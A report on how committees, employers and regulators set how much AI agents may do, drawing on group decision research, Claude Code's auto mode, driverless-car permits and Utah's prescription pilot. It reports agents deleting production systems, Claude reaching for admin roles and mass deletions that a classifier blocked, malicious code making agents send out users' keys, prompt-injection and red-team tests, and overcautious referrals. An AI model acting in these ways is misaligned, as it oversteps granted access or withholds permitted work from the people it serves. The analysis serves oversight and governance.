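Kerr and colleagues found that majority schemes have the widest empirical support. They knew of no study in which a group behaved as in the first row, which serves mainly as a baseline. The third row may describe groups whose members care little about the issue or care a great deal about harmony, which could easily be true of groups that give routine software approvals.

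Majority voting amplifies whatever most members already think. If each member would approve the reckless plan with probability 0.3, a majority committee approves it with about a quarter of that probability. If each member would approve it with probability 0.7, the committee's probability of approving it rises to 0.92, higher than any single member's.

The same arithmetic applies to an irrelevant influence, such as a slick sales demonstration that raises individual approval by 10 points. Kerr and colleagues compare a rise from 45 to 55 percent with one from 5 to 15 percent. In a committee of 11 that follows its majority, the first raises the chance of approval from about 37 to 63 percent, an increase more than twice as large as the original bias. The second raises it from practically zero to only 0.3 percent. Committees should therefore be most vulnerable to salesmanship when their members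 are already divided.

Experiments with mock juries fit this pattern fairly well. In one, a defendant's looks changed the conviction rate by 12 points among individual jurors and by 18 points among juries of four. In another, jurors were harsher when the defence lawyer behaved obnoxiously than when the prosecutor did, and deliberation removed the difference. The experimenters credited this to the discussion of evidence. Kerr and colleagues point out that the evidence was lopsided, so a majority process would have produced the same result without improving anyone's reasoning.

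Juries also show how an institution's norms can favor one outcome. When a criminal jury is evenly split before deliberation, it is about four times as likely to acquit as to convict. Kerr and colleagues attribute this to legal norms, chiefly the presumption of innocence and the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A hospital could adopt a similar norm for AI agents, placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy one. Its committee would then refuse many plans that split its members evenly.

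But a shared belief can push a group towards the wrong answer just as strongly. Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins tested groups of four on the conjunction error, the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. When three members had answered correctly on their own and one had not, 58 percent of the groups still chose the wrong answer, because it sounded better. In a company where everyone assumes that the fastest adopter wins, one enthusiast might have a similar advantage over several doubters.

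An experiment on framing provides a hint of this. Groups of three had to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. When the outcomes were presented as losses, six of the eight groups in which only one member favoured the gamble ended up choosing it. A board that sees refusal as falling behind its competitors is also choosing among losses. However, eight groups are very little evidence, and the pattern disappeared when members communicated by computer.

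*Propagation of individual bias through group judgment* (Bottom, Ladha and Miller, 2002) also found that majority rule combined individual information well for some problems but failed to reduce individual bias on the hardest. The difficult conditions included extreme probabilities and evidence that varied in how informative it was. Both are present when an institution uses a vendor's benchmark and a few weeks of trials to judge whether an agent will fail one time in 10,000.

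So the behaviour of individual users isn't enough to predict how committees will behave, even if the same people sit on them. A committee's decision depends a good deal on who has to convince whom. Most of this evidence comes from small groups in experiments. A real hospital committee has lawyers, records and an institutional memory, which could make it either more careful or more resistant to change.

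### A toy model of four gatekeepers

The prescription agent needs the consent of several gatekeepers, not just a committee, and any one of them can stop it. The following toy model uses invented numbers to show how refusals combine.

Suppose a reckless plan needs approval from four gatekeepers: the employer, the regulator, the insurer, and the lawyer who advises on what a court would do. Each wrongly approves the plan with probability 0.3. If their errors are independent, the plan passes all four with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.0081, so together they stop more than 99 percent of reckless plans even though each is rather unreliable.

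Now suppose that all four gatekeepers read the same test results from the vendor and share the same worry about losing business to a more permissive rival. If one is lenient, they all are, so the plan passes with probability 0.3. The last three gatekeepers create more paperwork without adding any protection. Epic's sepsis predictor shows how this could happen, because anyone who had relied on the company's internal validation would have made the same mistake.

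Real gatekeepers will be somewhere between these extremes. One way to represent that is to say that all four share a single judgement with probability *c* and otherwise judge independently. The chance that the plan passes is then 0.3*c* + 0.0081(1 − *c*). If 1,000 organisations each propose one such plan, and no organisation's outcome affects another's, the results are:

| Chance that the four share one judgement | Probability that a reckless plan passes | Reckless plans expected to pass, out of 1,000 | Probability that at least one passes |
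|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0081 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| 0.1 | 0.037 | 37 | almost 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.154 | 154 | almost 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 300 | almost 1 |

Even a small chance of shared judgement matters. At 10 percent, more than four times as many reckless plans pass as with full independence.

The last column is nearly the same in every row. A newspaper that looks for one reckless approval among the 1,000 organisations will find it whether the gatekeepers stop 99 percent of such plans or only 70 percent. The likelihood ratio for that discovery between the top and bottom rows is 1.0003, so it is almost no evidence for either rate. A single reckless case is therefore as easy to find among institutions as among private users. An advocate of the willingness limit can't answer the critics with one careful hospital either, since 700 of the 1,000 organisations refuse even in the bottom row.

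Random sampling would provide much stronger evidence. Suppose a researcher picks 20 of the organisations at random and finds that none of them let its plan through. This would happen 85 percent of the time if the gatekeepers were independent, but less than once in a thousand times if they were fully dependent. The 20 case files would thus shift the odds by a factor of about 1,000 in favour of independence, if the organisations opened their files and the researcher could recognise a reckless plan.

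The risk from reckless approvals depends on the size of the deployments as well as the share of approvals that are reckless. If eight plans pass, all from clinics with 500 patients each, 4,000 people are at risk. If one of the eight is instead from a hospital chain with two million patients, the other seven hardly affect the total. A survey that gives every organisation equal weight could miss the approval that puts the most people at risk.

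The model also leaves out what a proposer does after a refusal. A company that one insurer turns down can apply to another. With three insurers, each independently lenient with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66. If the company can choose among three candidates for each of the four roles, a reckless plan passes with probability 0.19, compared with 0.0081 when it has to accept the first answer. Companies can't usually choose among three regulators in one country, but they can choose among lawyers and insurers.

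The model also doesn't allow for errors that spread between organisations. If the same misleading evidence reaches every gatekeeper in the country, either all 1,000 reckless plans pass or none does. The average over many such episodes would still be 300 failures, but a bad episode would produce 1,000 at once. A single reckless approval would then be very informative, because it would imply that all the other reckless plans had passed too. To interpret a case, we therefore need to know how far the organisation's reasons for approving the plan were shared with other organisations.

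### When one actor is enough

So far every plan has needed the consent of several bodies. But some actions need nobody's consent, so the most reckless person able to take them can decide the outcome for everyone.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any one of several actors can take a step that affects them all. Each actor wants the best for everyone and makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether the step would do good. If each acts on that estimate, the most optimistic actor takes the step, and the more actors there are, the more optimistic that actor will be. Harmful steps therefore happen too often. The curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

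If each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the probability that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The same formula gave 0.9997 for the 1,000 organisations. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a step whose true value is −1, which actors estimate with random errors of typical size 1. A lone actor has a 16 percent chance of mistaking the step for a good one. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50 percent with four actors and 97 percent with 20.

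This can happen even if no one is selfish or biased. In a large group, the average estimate may be very accurate while the highest is wildly wrong, and here the outcome depends on the highest. One historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

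The curse also works in reverse. When every member of a group has a veto, the most pessimistic member decides, and good proposals fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council as an example, and the four gatekeepers are in the same position. If each independently refuses a sound plan with probability 0.3, together they block 76 percent of sound plans, along with nearly all reckless ones. This gives people with a good plan a reason to bypass the gatekeepers, as the AI Futures Project expects them to do.

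How easily an AI agent can get into an institution's systems depends on who is able to give it access. If any employee can lend it a password, one willing employee is enough. In a hospital with 1,000 employees, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing this, the probability that at least one does is 63 percent. The agent will probably get in even if the hospital's policy is excellent and its typical employee is cautious.

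Even so, the damage in such a case would usually stop at that hospital. Total harm across the country would depend on how many hospitals had the same problem, so typical conduct would still matter. Austin's rabbits were different because they bred, so one release was enough to populate a continent. The closest parallel among uses of AI agents is an agent that spreads harmful software by itself. In that case, the most reckless individual matters far more than the typical institution, and evidence that hospitals are cautious does not show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deliberate misuse separately, which fits this distinction.

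Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should follow a "principle of conformity" and make themselves less likely to act alone. One way is to act only if the expected benefit exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of people who could act. An actor who is about to go ahead should consider what it means that nobody else has. People could also hold a majority vote or defer to existing laws and customs.

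Bostrom and colleagues admit that history gives their principle of conformity uncertain support. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, treats this concession as a serious weakness in the case for conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that unilateral successes may simply be more memorable than the failures. If so, the historical record overrepresents memorable cases, as a collection of famous agent accidents does, and neither side can settle the matter by listing examples.

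Deferring to the law also has a limit, because when each country makes its own rules, countries become the actors, and the one with the most favourable view of a technology is the most likely to permit it. If a harm can cross borders, careful regulators in most countries may achieve little if one country is lenient.

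## How employers set what agents may do

The employer is usually the first gatekeeper for an agent at work, and it owns most of the systems in which the agent would act. Most employers set an agent's autonomy through several decisions. They choose a task, grant credentials, configure the software, decide who checks the results and, if all goes well, give more people access to the agent. A mistake in one of these decisions can undo the precautions taken in the others.

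The most detailed evidence comes from people who build such agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Most of the survey results concern 86 systems already in production or on trial with real users.

### Choosing the task

Sixteen of the 20 teams set the order of their agent's steps in advance. For example, one agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It does each step by itself but can't choose to do something else. The only team that let its agent explore freely confined it to an isolated sandbox and put its output through rigorous automated checks.

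The survey also found that 68 percent of deployed agents run at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47 percent run fewer than five. Research prototypes run for longer. The interviewed teams said they limited the steps on purpose, partly because an agent's planning is unpredictable. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of organisations.

A step count is a poor measure of danger, though. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database with one request, while an agent that reads 200 documents may be harmless. A company can keep its agents under ten steps and still delegate too much if one of those steps is irreversible.

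A task can also look safer than it is when errors surface late. Developers can check code right away by compiling it and running its tests, but the insurance agent's mistakes appear only later, as lost money or patients left waiting. A manager who judges that agent by its first few weeks will see few problems even if the agent performs badly.

### Handing over credentials

The interviewed teams also limited their agents' access. One agent could read production systems but could only write bug reports, which engineers reviewed. Others could make changes, which were checked against fixed rules in a sandbox before they reached production. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it.

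That last arrangement limits the agent to what its user could do, but engineers may hold far more rights than a given job requires. An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows the risk. An AWS engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool, to fix a minor bug in Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend. According to @IT, Kiro had a system operator's rights and chose to delete the production environment and rebuild it from scratch. Cost Explorer was down for 13 hours in one of AWS's China regions.

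Unlike PocketOS, AWS has many people who could overrule a colleague. But their refusal matters only if the plan needs their consent, and an agent with enough permissions can act without it.

The facts fit two explanations. The agent may have chosen badly, since few engineers would delete a live environment to fix a small bug. Or it may have had permissions the job didn't need, in which case a careless person or a faulty script could have done the same damage. @IT gives the outage only a few lines in a survey of accidents, which is too little to apportion blame. The second explanation is more useful to an employer, because narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion even if the agent attempted it.

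Anthropic has described near misses involving its own staff. One employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In another session, it tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode's classifier blocked the actions in both cases. Anthropic cites these cases to show that the classifier works, but they also suggest that its engineers' credentials gave broad access.

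Attackers can exploit an agent's access too. @IT describes an attack on users of Nx, a tool for managing large code repositories, in which malicious code prompted the agents on developers' computers to search for passwords and keys, then sent what they found to outsiders. The danger is common, since 69 percent of the deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues retrieve confidential data.

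### Settings fixed by an administrator

A company can also control the agent's software centrally. In Claude Code, an administrator does this through managed settings, which the company distributes to all its developers. Anthropic's *Permission modes* and *Configure auto mode* describe how strictly each kind of setting binds those developers.

| What the administrator sets | Effect | How a developer can get round it |
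|---|---|---|
| Default mode | Determines how a new session starts | Start the session with a different option, or switch modes later |
| Soft block | The classifier refuses a kind of action in auto mode | Write a personal exception, or ask for that exact action |
| Hard block | The classifier refuses in auto mode even if the user asks | Leave auto mode, or run the command by hand |
| Deny rule | Claude Code refuses matching actions in every mode | No override within Claude Code |

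The soft block is the easiest to misunderstand. A developer's own exception overrides it, though the administrator who wrote it may believe it is company policy. Anthropic warns that the combination is "not a hard policy boundary". A deny rule is much firmer, but it blocks only the actions it matches, and a developer may be able to get the same result with another command.

Administrators can also weaken the rules by accident. Anthropic supplies built-in rules for each list of blocked actions, and an administrator's new list replaces them unless it includes a special entry to keep them. A company that meant only to add one soft block about its databases could drop the built-in blocks on production deployments and on downloading and running unknown code.

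The built-in rules change as well. Until July 2026, auto mode's settings treated a repository's main branch, the shared version that other developers build on, as protected unless a company named different branches. Anthropic then removed that entry, and agents may now push changes to the main branch by default. A company that had never changed the setting gave its agents more freedom without deciding to. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code lists dozens of changes in a typical week, so an administrator who wants to decide on each change to the rules must read many entries.

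### The new default in Claude Code

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, an administrator on a Team plan had to approve it before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). By October, it was available unless an administrator blocked it.

| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode | What happened if an administrator did nothing |
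|---|---|---|
| March | Preview on Team plans | Nobody on the plan could use it |
| 14 August | Default for individual and Team plans, optional on Enterprise plans and cloud platforms | Team sessions started in auto mode, Enterprise sessions did not |
| Between about 11 September and 3 October | Default on every plan and provider | Enterprise sessions started in auto mode too |

According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026), the delay for Enterprise customers was meant to give administrators time to evaluate the feature. The delay ended with version 2.1.283, which made auto mode the built-in starting mode for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. The change came between the week of 7 to 11 September, the date Anthropic's *What's new* gives for version 2.1.269, and 3 October, when the changelog refers to version 2.1.288.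 Anthropic had announced the plan on 7 August and promised to notify Enterprise administrators beforehand, so they had at least five weeks to object.

There are two exceptions. Sessions still start with manual approval at organisations that use a special configuration for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health information, though developers there can switch to auto or bypass mode. The other exception is for scripts that run Claude Code with nobody present. Since version 2.1.302, a script that doesn't specify a mode starts with manual approval, and Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance.

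In a note of 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps. The change would apply to individual and Team plans the next week, and Enterprise administrators would get an email before it applied to them.

It is tempting to conclude that a vendor raised the autonomy its customers permit, but that isn't quite right. A company that had not blocked bypass mode already permitted more than auto mode gives. The new default changed the typical session instead. Someone who had never chosen a mode went from approving most actions to approving few. Someone who had chosen bypass mode as the default stayed there, unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch. So the people whose sessions changed automatically were mostly the ones who had kept the prompts on. (Some of them had written rules broad enough to let almost any command through,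 and auto mode suspends those rules, which makes it stricter for them.)

Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

An administrator who wanted to evaluate auto mode had to rely largely on evidence that Anthropic had produced or paid for. Besides the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic published two outside evaluations:

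- Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught.
- Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for the agent to read. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

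The second result is limited evidence of how much auto mode's classifier helps, because the latest Claude models fell for only 0.09 percent of the attacks on average in bypass mode, which runs without it. The Apollo test is more relevant to an administrator, although Anthropic cautions that the test's attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted and that the 7 percent is not a miss rate for ordinary use.

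If administrators all read the same vendor's tests, any flaw in those tests can mislead all of them, as with the gatekeepers in the toy model who shared one judgement.

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that final authority over a consequential action belongs to the organisation that authorises it and is accountable for the result. A model's developer may know the model best, but it doesn't know the customer's contracts and internal approvals, or how much damage a particular action could do there. Wang accepts that developers should decide whether to release a dangerous model. The paper also promotes a control scheme that Wang designed, so Wang has an interest in its conclusion, but the point about local knowledge doesn't depend on that scheme. By that standard, a default is acceptable if the customer can change it and has someone who considers doing so. A large bank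 probably has such a person, but a twelve-person firm on a Team plan may not.

### Review by people

In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74 percent of respondents relied on people to check whether an agent's output was correct, and 52 percent used a second language model as a judge. Pan and colleagues describe human checking as the main method of evaluation. But respondents could name several methods, so the 74 percent figure shows that human checking is common but doesn't measure how heavily respondents relied on it.

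In one of the interviewed teams, the agent recommends a repair to a live system and an engineer carries it out, so no repair happens if the engineer isn't paying attention. With a permission prompt, an inattentive person can approve the action with a click, as most of Anthropic's testers did. An employer that wants real supervision of a rare, dangerous action might therefore do better to have an employee perform it.

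Other teams use a second model to choose which answers experts review. The model scores its confidence in each answer, and experts get the doubtful cases plus a random sample of the confident ones. This method is weakest at catching wrong answers that the second model is confident in. If experts sample one confident answer in 20, an average of 19 such mistakes will go out before they see the first.

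Some companies let employees decide how closely to review an agent's actions. Vorwerck reports that Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most work but checks every action himself when a session touches production systems. A less careful colleague with the same access could skip this check, since it is Kunsman's own habit. Gusto also routes agents' connections to other systems through a proxy that restricts their tools and inspects what passes through.

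### Opening the agent to more people

Many companies first deploy agents for their own staff. Pan and colleagues found that 52 percent of the deployed agents they studied mainly serve employees and 40 percent serve customers. The teams they interviewed said mistakes inside the company do less harm and an expert is usually nearby. Even agents for outside users tend to assist a professional, who has the final say.

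A successful trial can miss serious problems. An agent with a serious error rate of 1 percent would still complete 300 trial tasks without a serious error about 5 percent of the time, so an error-free trial of that size can't confidently rule out a rate just below 1 percent. At 10,000 tasks a day, such a rate would mean nearly 100 serious errors daily. The trial also won't reveal problems that arise only at full size, like the one in Summer Yue's mailbox.

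Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) and relied instead on user feedback and on comparing versions in use. Approval of an agent could also stop being valid after a model upgrade, because the upgrade could break an agent that had worked before. Some teams kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

Garner Health, an American health technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees in February 2026, connected it to its customer and data systems, and later made auto mode the default. Evan Magnussen, who manages its engineering platform, told Vorwerck that the company could be confident because it had standard workflows and records of what the agents did. He said that letting everyone build their own without such records would be very dangerous. Records help a company find an error and stop it from recurring, but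 they can't undo the original error.

### How far the survey evidence reaches

The two best-known figures from Pan and colleagues are based on few answers. The 68 percent comes from 60 responses to the question about steps, and the 74 percent from 31 responses to the question about evaluation. Even in a random sample, the margins of error would be about 12 and 15 percentage points.

Pan and colleagues recruited participants through a Berkeley conference and online course, a meetup, social media and their own professional contacts, so the sample wasn't random. They also looked only at agents that had reached production or a trial, so the survey can't show how many proposals a company refused or how many agents it withdrew after an accident. They present the study as a picture of leading practice and warn against treating its figures as fixed rates for all companies.

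The respondents were builders, which also limits what the study can show about who sets an agent's autonomy. Technical performance, which includes reliability, was the main challenge for 38 percent of them, while only 17 percent named compliance and 3 percent governance. Many of the limits may therefore come from engineers who don't trust the agent yet, and those limits could loosen quickly once it improves. There is also some evidence of firmer gatekeeping, since in five of the 20 interviewed teams the security and compliance requirements of older systems restricted what the agent could do or where the company could use it.

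The data are also old for this field, since the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. In 2026, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent in auto mode at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and delivered three sets of code changes. That is far more than ten steps of work, though one customer story in a vendor's article doesn't establish a trend.

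Newer surveys cover more companies, with less detail on autonomy. *Context Engineering* (Vishnyakova, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of 3,235 respondents in 24 countries, in which about 75 percent of organisations planned to deploy agents within two years. These plans reveal little about how closely anyone will supervise the agents. The paper also cites quarterly surveys of American executives by the consultancy KPMG, in which the share of companies deploying agents rose from 11 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 42 percent in the third, then fell to 26 percent in the fourth.

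Vishnyakova attributes the fall to companies moving from pilots to systems fit for production. That explanation would suggest caution, since a company that holds back an agent after trying it is acting as a gatekeeper. With about 130 executives per survey, the fall is probably too large to be due to chance. But it could also mean that executives had become stricter about what they called an agent.

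### How staff change the rule

Employers also set rules in response to what their staff already do, including their unapproved use of agents. For example, an employee connects an agent to a work account without asking, and it saves time. Colleagues do the same, and a manager later discovers that some of the team's work depends on the agent. Banning it would now visibly disrupt that work, which a ban at the start would not have done, so the manager is more likely to approve it.

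The manager will probably also hear about a larger share of the successes than of the failures. Suppose 100 employees have each secretly given an agent one task, and five of the tasks went badly wrong. If 40 percent of the employees whose tasks succeeded mention it, but only 10 percent of those whose tasks failed do, the manager will hear of 38 successes and 0.5 failures on average. The failure rate will appear to be about 1.3 percent when it is actually 5 percent.

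It is hard to know how often employees use agents against company policy. The AI Futures Project claims that people often adopt AI this way, but its evidence is mostly about chatbots, and people who hide a tool from their employer may also hide it in a survey. Companies can prevent some of this use by technical means. Since September 2026, for example, a managed setting in Claude Code has let companies limit which services their machines can use to reach a model. The setting does not affect other developers' agents or employees' own laptops.

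The second route is routine bypassing, in which staff evade the safeguards on an employer-approved tool so often that a manager or the vendor redesigns them. According to Anthropic's announcement, Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Vorwerck's longer account describes the move as a security upgrade, but in it Martin Emde, who works on Gusto's AI tools, mainly recalls prompts slowing his team down, and Kunsman wanted the speed of bypass mode without its risks. Gusto's motives were evidently mixed, and both accounts come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

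Auto mode is more permissive than the official rule that a person approves each action, but stricter than bypass mode. If Anthropic's experiment is representative, the classifier also stops more dangerous commands than people do in practice. Gusto found that the classifier had blocked something in about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the blocked actions would have caused harm.

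Nuro was stricter. Its engineers also disliked the prompts, but the company refused to let them skip the prompts because it thought the security and legal risks were too great. Kai Zhou, a Nuro engineer, began building a substitute in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90 percent of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. He dropped the project when auto mode appeared. The staff's impatience still led to a change in the rule, but the company's refusal to allow unchecked actions limited what could replace it.

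When a vendor responds to bypassing, the effects spread much further. The share of Claude Code's command-line users who had written rules to let shell commands run unprompted was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and Anthropic cited this when it made auto mode the default. The habits of individual developers helped to change the starting mode at companies whose own staff may have read every prompt. This links reckless users to institutions more strongly than any single accident does, because an employer doesn't have to be reckless to be affected if it leaves the default unchanged.

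Individuals can also be stricter than their employer. Zhou goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, and Magnussen has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both are more cautious when an action affects someone else. To make this habit a company rule, an administrator could require a prompt before such actions or forbid them.

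## How regulators permit or forbid autonomous operation

In some fields, an employer cannot decide alone how much an agent may do, because the law reserves part of that decision for a public authority. Regulators use three main tools to exercise this authority.

| Tool | What fixes permitted autonomy | Evidence the regulator wants | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before use | The terms of the permit | Test results, usually before the public is exposed | Medical devices, driverless cars |
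| Required human decision | The steps that the law reserves for a person | Proof that a suitable person is in place and able to intervene | EU AI Act, California's law on firing |
| Outcome duty | The company's own view of what it can answer for | Results, and records of how the company controlled the risk | UK financial regulation |

Regulatory tools can overlap. A British bank needs authorisation before it offers most financial services, but that authorisation covers the bank and its activities, and the bank chooses its own software.

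### An eye test that no doctor reads

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the FDA had authorised to operate autonomously, without a clinician interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the decision. The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the trial, but a contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from the results until the end.

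The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training, took the pictures and submitted them to the program. At the same visit, a certified photographer took wider, three-dimensional images with another camera. Three expert readers graded those without seeing the program's answer, and their majority verdict served as the truth. The results for the 819 patients with a usable answer from both sides were as follows (the two kinds of error come from subtraction):

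| | Experts found disease | Experts found none or only mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Program detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| Program did not | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the program clears. After a planned statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2 percent and specificity was 90.7 percent. The goals, which IDx had discussed with the FDA in advance, were 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity.

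The trial's formal test used lower thresholds than those goals. It had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent, and it did so comfortably. But the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so a true value slightly below the 85 percent goal remains plausible. The interval for specificity was entirely above its goal.

Forty patients had no expert grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the program had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7 percent, still above 75 percent. In another 33 cases, the program rejected the photographs as too poor to use.

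An almost identical version of the program had reached 97 percent sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to a stricter reference standard, less expert photography and a less selected group of patients. A regulator that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected 3 misses per 100 diseased patients instead of about 13. Hospitals that used Epic's sepsis predictor faced a similar unexpected gap.

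The program, which works without a doctor, missed 13 of every 100 cases but caught 37 of the 38 patients whose disease threatened their sight. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had lower average sensitivities, of 33, 34 and 73 percent. Fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams, so for many patients the alternative was no examination.

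The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the program to one model of camera and to adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease. The program does not treat patients. Those who test positive are referred to a specialist, and those who get no result are retested or referred. IDx also had to supply a protocol stating how large a software change would require a new submission to the FDA before sale. Companies that use Claude Code have no equivalent protection when Anthropic changes auto mode's built-in rules.

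*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes another prospective study, which the manufacturer ran at eight primary care sites when it later paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera. Competitors test their products similarly. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a rival program, with more than 1,200 patients in all.

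IDx-DR has a great deal of autonomy and very little agency, as Feng and colleagues define those terms. Safin and Balta (2026) argue in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that this is the sensible combination. The more autonomy a system has, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so the less it should be able to change. They rank agency on five levels, from reasoning about supplied material to making changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and entries in official records. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but it helps explain why the FDA could let IDx-DR work unsupervised years before anyone considered the same for prescriptions.

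### Staged permits for driverless cars

California grants autonomy to driverless cars in stages, because a car acts on the world from its first trip and nothing like a 900-patient clinical trial can establish that it is safe. A company first tests with a safety driver in the car, then without one, and finally opens the service to the public. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues a separate permit for each stage, and the permit limits where and in what conditions the cars may drive. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

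Cruise, the driverless car subsidiary of General Motors, had passed every stage by August 2023, when the commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Days later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet in the city at the DMV's request.

On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

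The second reason was that, according to the DMV, Cruise at first showed officials only the footage up to the initial stop, and they learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole recording. Later, a law firm that Cruise had hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators but had internet trouble, and that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

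The suspension shows the main strength of a staged permit. The DMV could end Cruise's driverless operation in a day while leaving its permit for testing with a safety driver in force, which returned the company to the first stage. One accident was enough to justify the suspension because every Cruise car ran the same software. But the cars stayed on the road for 22 days after the accident, partly because the DMV relied on Cruise to report what had happened.

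California still uses the staged permits, but a state law passed in 2024 added a check that doesn't depend on what the company chooses to disclose. Police previously couldn't write a ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic rule, because there was no driver to cite. Since July 2026, officers who see a violation can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

### Utah's experiment with prescription renewals

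The closest real counterpart to the hypothetical prescription agent is a pilot in Utah, where a system from the health technology company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. State and federal law don't technically allow an AI program to do this, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report published by KUER. Utah waived the requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

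Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates such waivers. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the office can adjust how an existing rule applies to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry. In the office's agreement with Doctronic (2026), that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The agreement lasts 12 months from signature. The state's medical board gives 6 January as the start date, so the agreement would run until January 2027.

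Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describe the main terms:

- The system can renew 190 common medications for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them.
- It may not handle controlled substances, start a new prescription or change a treatment plan. Painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections are all off the list.
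- Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication. After that, the system sends renewals in that class directly to the pharmacy and refers uncertain cases to a doctor.

In April, the state told its medical board that the pilot was in its first phase, in which physicians review every recommendation, although early headlines had given the impression that they had already stopped reviewing them. The state has since published results from the first five months, when physicians were still reviewing every recommendation.

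The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the reviewing doctor agreed 91 percent of the time and wanted more information, such as a lab result, the other 9 percent. When it referred a case, the doctor considered this overcautious 31 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 requests, the system would have renewed about 65 for which the doctor wanted more information, and referred about 87 needlessly in the doctor's view. The state's AI office called the overcaution "appropriate and welcome" and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it.

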